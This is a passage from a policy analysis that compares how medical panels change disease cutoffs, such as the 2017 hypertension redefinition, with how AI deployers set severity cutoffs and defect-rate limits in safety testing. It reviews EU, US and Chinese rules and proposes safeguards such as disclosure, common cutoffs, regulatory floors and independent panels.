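In *Guidance for modifying the definition of diseases*, Doust, Vandvik and colleagues (2017) proposed eight points for panels to consider before they change a definition. The 13-member working group included people from the World Health Organization and an international network of guideline developers. It started with 12 issues from the medical literature and reduced them to eight through rounds of written feedback and a one-day meeting.

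The table paraphrases the items and applies them to hypertension. The harms come from Doust, Treadwell and Bell, in *Widening Disease Definitions*.

| Item | Question for the panel | Hypertension in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition changes | How do the old and new definitions differ? | 140/90 became 130/80 |
| Number of people affected | How many people gain or lose the diagnosis? | The share of US adults with it rose from 31.9% to 45.6% |
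| Trigger | Why change the definition now? | New trial evidence, especially SPRINT |
| Prognostic ability | How well does the new definition predict serious illness? | Studies had linked pressures below 140/90 to higher risk |
| Precision and accuracy | Would a repeated test give the same answer? | Someone near 130 may be above it one day and below it the next |
| Potential benefits | What do the newly diagnosed gain? | Fewer heart attacks and strokes among those at high risk |
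| Potential harms | What could the diagnosis or treatment do to them? | Anxiety, insurance problems, fainting, kidney failure |
| Balance | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | Probably for some people at high risk, but doubtful for most others |

The items on benefits and harms concern only people whose diagnosis changes. *How Will Patients Benefit From Redefining Obesity?* (Sharma, 2017) quotes the guidance's warning that panels should not assume a treatment tested on severe cases will also help milder ones. Critics of the hypertension guideline made the same point about the SPRINT trial.

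There is little evidence that panels use the checklist. Doust and colleagues illustrated it with a panel's discussion of diabetes in pregnancy and asked groups writing new guidelines to test it. Bell and two colleagues applied it to the hypertension guideline, but as outsiders after the guideline was published, and two of the three had helped write the checklist. They concluded that some high-risk people would benefit but most of the newly diagnosed could only be worse off, according to *Reforming disease definitions* (Moynihan, Brodersen and colleagues, 2019).

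Moynihan, Brodersen and colleagues propose that new panels use the checklist. Family doctors would lead these panels, members of the public would take part, and nobody with financial ties to industry would have a vote. Specialists with such ties could still give evidence. The group acknowledges that little evidence supports its proposal so far.

### Safeguards the two fields share

A documented panel, declared interests and an estimate of how many cases will change category all help outsiders judge a new cutoff, and they work best together. Oklahoma had a competent panel and an estimate, but the estimate didn't reach the commission. Medical panels declared their interests, but readers still had to trust that those interests hadn't affected the decision.

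The effect of changing the cutoff in an AI test would be easy to estimate. If the company behind System A moved its severity cutoff from 3 to 4, 30 of the system's 50 defects would become passes. Whoever approves the change should see that number and read some of the 30 outputs, since only their labels would change.

The safeguard that seems hardest to get around is a measure that the people moving the cutoff don't control. NAEP is such a measure for school tests. In medicine, the number of strokes or deaths in the whole population can serve this purpose, but the rate among diagnosed patients can't. Suppose 319 of 1,000 adults have hypertension under the old definition and 16 of them die within ten years, a death rate of 5%. The new definition adds 137 people, of whom 2 die. The death rate among patients falls to 18 out of 456, or 3.9%, although the same people have died. Doust, Treadwell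 and Bell warn that people can mistake this drop for better care and use it to justify diagnosing even milder cases.

An outside test with a fixed cutoff could play NAEP's role for AI. If a developer's own defect rate fell from 5% to 2% while its rate on the outside test stayed level, readers would have good reason to ask whether the developer's cutoff had moved. MLCommons' relative grades are poorly suited to this because the reference system can change. The violation rates behind the grades would work better, as long as the prompts, the judge and the definition of a violation stayed the same.

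## Which rules could govern the cutoff in AI evaluation?

As of December 2026, a deployer in the European Union or the United States is mostly free to set its own severity cutoff. The main rules on AI risk require some companies to decide for themselves which risks they will accept. Most of these rules concern catastrophes or a limited set of high-risk uses, so they don't apply to a chatbot that writes gory stories.

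### What the law requires so far

| Instrument | Who sets the line | Who can see it | Who can reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | The company that sells a high-risk AI system | Regulators | Regulators, once the duty applies |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The model's developer | The EU's AI Office | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | The model's developer | Anyone, since the developer has to publish it | Nobody clearly, though the state can fine a developer for breaking its own rules |
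| Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency | Whoever runs the test | Whoever the tester shows it to | Nobody |

Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a rule about cutoffs. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires companies to reduce a high-risk system's risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". They must also test the system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A defect rate with a fixed cutoff and acceptance limit seems to fit this description, but the article gives no figure for either.

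The duty hasn't taken effect yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it for many systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI built into other products. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, but probably not tools for writing fiction.

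The Code of Practice, which helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, is voluntary, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers of the most capable models who sign it commit to setting their own criteria for acceptable "systemic risk" (large-scale harm from such models) and using them to decide whether to go ahead. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, access models and recall them, so it could presumably object to far too lenient criteria. But the Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers these models "and not AI systems", so it doesn't govern the cutoff a deployer uses to test a product.

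SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, including their thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, quotes the law's definition of such a risk: it must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York and Illinois have passed laws with similar provisions. A chatbot that helps someone threaten one person falls far below this cutoff.

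California developers also have to send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). A developer can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This may encourage vagueness, because a company that promises a jailbreak success rate below 1% is easier to catch breaking its promise than one that promises "appropriate" safeguards.

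Developers do set something like severity cutoffs for disasters, but at different levels. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's compliance framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. xAI's 2025 framework started at more than 100 deaths or the same amount of damage. OpenAI's framework reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An accident that killed 500 people would be above Anthropic's and xAI's cutoffs but below OpenAI's.

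NIST gives advice on testing and leaves the goals to the tester. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST, January 2026) announced a draft of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) announced a second draft, which helps organisations build tests around their own objectives. Neither announcement mentions a severity cutoff or an acceptance limit. Singapore AISI's best-practice document for evaluations (2026) explicitly excludes red teaming and the interpretation of results.

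### Two rules that do reach content

According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent since 2 December 2026. Under the wording given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company can't sell a system made for this purpose. It also can't sell one for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it.

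The ban on intimate images contains a small cutoff: it exempts edits to an existing picture that expose no more of a person's intimate parts and don't change the nature of any sexual activity shown. But the law sets no maximum rate at which a system may produce banned images. If a system produced one in 10,000 attempts, a court might have to decide whether its safeguards were reliable.

China's rules are more numerical. ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a translation of an earlier technical document, defines a "sampling qualified rate" as the percentage of samples with none of 31 listed risks. This is the complement of a defect rate, and the state defines what counts as a defect. A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has been in effect since November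 2025.

According to Tech Jacks Solutions, when a provider tests its service under this standard, the service must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions that it should refuse, and may refuse at most 5% of a sample of 300 legitimate questions. The second limit prevents a company from passing by making its service refuse everything. In a note on the standard, CSET, the research centre that published the translation *Cybersecurity Technology*, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies update their models.

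### How developers choose the risks they accept

Stelling and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

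Every developer scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. None documented how it had set that tolerance, and almost all scored 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning research and information from industry forums.

No developer scored above 10% for setting numerical limits on how often its safeguards could fail, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. That seems too low for xAI, whose August 2025 framework set a limit of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. The reviewers may have counted that limit under another criterion.

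The review covers documents only, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its score. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, however lenient. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could score well with thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute published scores for five companies on similar criteria. For setting a risk tolerance, xAI got 57%, Meta 24%, OpenAI 16%, Anthropic 7% and Google DeepMind 3%. All five got 0% for consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators, and 0% for justifying any departure from the levels of risk that other industries accept. These scores concern catastrophic risks, but the companies seem unlikely to have consulted the public about gore either.

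Written limits can also weaken when competitors weaken theirs. The versions Stelling and colleagues reviewed allowed Anthropic and OpenAI to consider rivals' practices when judging whether their own safeguards were adequate. The Future of Life Institute reported that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels.

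### A deployer that wants to move its cutoff from 3 to 5

Suppose a company sells a crime-writing tool built on System A, the invented system with 1,000 scored outputs. The company releases a version only if its defect rate is at most 3%. At a severity cutoff of 3, the rate is 5%, so the tool fails. The company wants to raise the cutoff to 5, where the rate is 0.8%, because its customers are adults who want gore in their stories.

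The change would turn 42 of the 50 defects into passes. Suppose that 33 of the 42 are gory scenes from stories and 9 are threats that a user could send to a real person. The company has a good case for passing the scenes but not the threats. None of the EU or US rules described above would stop the company from passing both, or require it to tell anyone.

Six kinds of rule could change this, and other fields have tried something like each of them.

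| Rule | Problem it addresses | Where people have tried something similar |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer chooses a cutoff and discloses it | Readers don't know what a defect rate counts | Toxicology, where EPA asks assessors to justify their benchmark response in writing |
| The deployer fixes the cutoff before testing | A deployer can pick whichever cutoff gives a pass | Economics, where some researchers commit to an analysis plan |
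| The deployer publishes the full exceedance curve | One rate hides how severe the defects are | Medicine, where decision curves show a test's usefulness at many thresholds |
| Everyone reports at a common cutoff and may use a local one for decisions | Rates from different companies aren't comparable | Banking and toxicology |
| A regulator sets a floor that no deployer may relax | The people harmed may not be the deployer's customers | Manufacturing, where buyers often allow no critical defects |
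| An independent panel approves the cutoff | The company that benefits from a pass also sets the test | School exams and medical guidelines |

### Rules that leave the decision with the deployer

Disclosure is the least burdensome rule. The company would publish its new cutoff, the old one and its reason for the change. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a changelog in its template for safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment when a company gives no reasons, and disclosure would help with this.

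The crime-writing company could comply by stating that it had moved its cutoff from 3 to 5 to suit adult fiction. Its customers might be happy with that. But someone who received one of the threats would probably never have seen the statement and couldn't have stopped the change anyway.

Fixing the cutoff in advance would prevent the company from changing it for the test it has just failed, but not from choosing a lenient cutoff for the next test. The company could write down a cutoff of 5 today and test System A again on 1,000 new prompts. With a true rate near 0.8%, the system would almost certainly meet the 3% limit. Article 9 is a little stronger because it also requires the thresholds to be appropriate to the system's purpose.

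An advance commitment also makes honest corrections harder. If testers discovered halfway through that the judge gives a 4 to every battle scene, however mild, they would still have to finish the planned analysis and report the corrected one beside it. Someone outside the company would need to hold a dated copy of the plan, or the company could rewrite it later.

If the company published the exceedance curve, it could use a cutoff of 5 for its own decision, and readers could still see that 5% of outputs scored above 3. The curve would be harder to explain than one number, but it would make it difficult to present the drop from 5% to 0.8% as an improvement in the tool.

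The curve wouldn't reveal the threats, because it shows the 42 outputs only as 30 scores of 4 and 12 scores of 5. A gory scene counts the same as a threat with the same score. To judge whether the new cutoff was reasonable, a reader would need separate curves for fiction and threats, or a sample of the outputs. Nobody would have to act on what the curve showed, either, so the company could publish it and release the tool the same day.

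With a common cutoff, the company would report two rates, such as "0.8% above 5, our release standard, and 5% above 3, the common standard". Under a similar EPA reporting rule, assessors give the dose for 10% extra risk even if they base the limit on another level. The EU's definition of default serves a similar purpose for banks. The company's claim that the genre needs gore would look plausible if other crime-writing tools also had a rate of about 5% at the common cutoff, but if their rate were 2%, customers would have reason to ask why this tool's was higher.

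Of the four rules that leave the decision with the deployer, this one takes the most work. Some organisation would have to maintain the scale, the judge and the prompts, and keep old versions available so that rates from different years could be compared. MLCommons already does much of this work, though without a full severity scale.

Buyers might also treat the common cutoff as the correct one. A school and a publisher could both start demanding a low rate of responses above severity 3, although the publisher has no reason to. The crime-writing company would then have to choose between losing sales and making its tool refuse scenes that its users want. Comparing each kind of product separately would reduce this pressure, but someone would have to decide which products belong together.

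### Rules that take part of the decision away

A floor suits harms to people outside the deal between company and customer. Regulators could require every deployer to count threats against real people as defects, whatever cutoff it uses for fiction. The company would then have 17 defects, made up of the 8 outputs that scored above 5 and the 9 threats, and its defect rate would be 1.7%. That is below its 3% limit, so it could still release the tool.

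The floor would need its own acceptance limit to prevent this. Buyers of kettles often allow no critical defects in the sample, and a regulator could similarly allow no threats in 1,000 outputs. The company would have to fix the 9 threats before release but could keep its gory scenes. Finding no threats in the sample would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, so the regulator shouldn't describe that result as proof that the tool never produces them.

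Someone also has to write the list of harms. A narrow list leaves out harms nobody thought of. A long one gives a government a way to control what people can read, since it could require chatbots to refuse to criticize it and call this a safety standard. The EU's ban seems easier to defend because it covers two kinds of material that harm identifiable people or children. Threats are a harder case because a crime novel may well contain a threatening letter, and the judge would need to see the surrounding conversation to tell whether the letter was part of a story.

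An independent panel could make that distinction. Before approving the change, its members would ask how many outputs would change category, a question from the checklist that Doust and colleagues wrote for medical panels. Then they would read the 42 outputs. They might approve a cutoff of 5 for fiction and keep 3 for text that a user could send to somebody, a combination that also gives a defect rate of 1.7%. Unlike a floor written years earlier, their decision could reflect what this tool does.

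In the survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the kind of risk, agreed that independent audits before deployment would effectively reduce it, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. But the survey asked about large-scale risks from general-purpose models. An audit worth paying for in those cases might be excessive for a small company's writing tool.

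A panel that had to approve every version of every chatbot would quickly fall behind, because panels are slow and AI companies update their products often. It could instead set cutoffs for whole types of product, such as adult fiction or children's tutoring, and look at individual companies only when they asked for an exception. The crime-writing company would then already have a cutoff, and would have to argue its case only if it wanted a different one.

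Panels are also difficult to make independent in practice. Most members of the medical panels described earlier had ties to industry, and AI companies employ many of the people who understand these tests best. A company can also consult a panel and ignore it. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed its leaders to decide without the participation of its Safety Advisory Group. None of the 12 developers that Stelling and colleagues reviewed had committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

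A panel for severity cutoffs would therefore need the right to see the outputs, publish its reasons and refuse a change. It could then give a say to people the company has little reason to consider, such as those who have received threats. They might still disagree with novelists on the panel about whether a threatening letter in a novel is severe enough to count.
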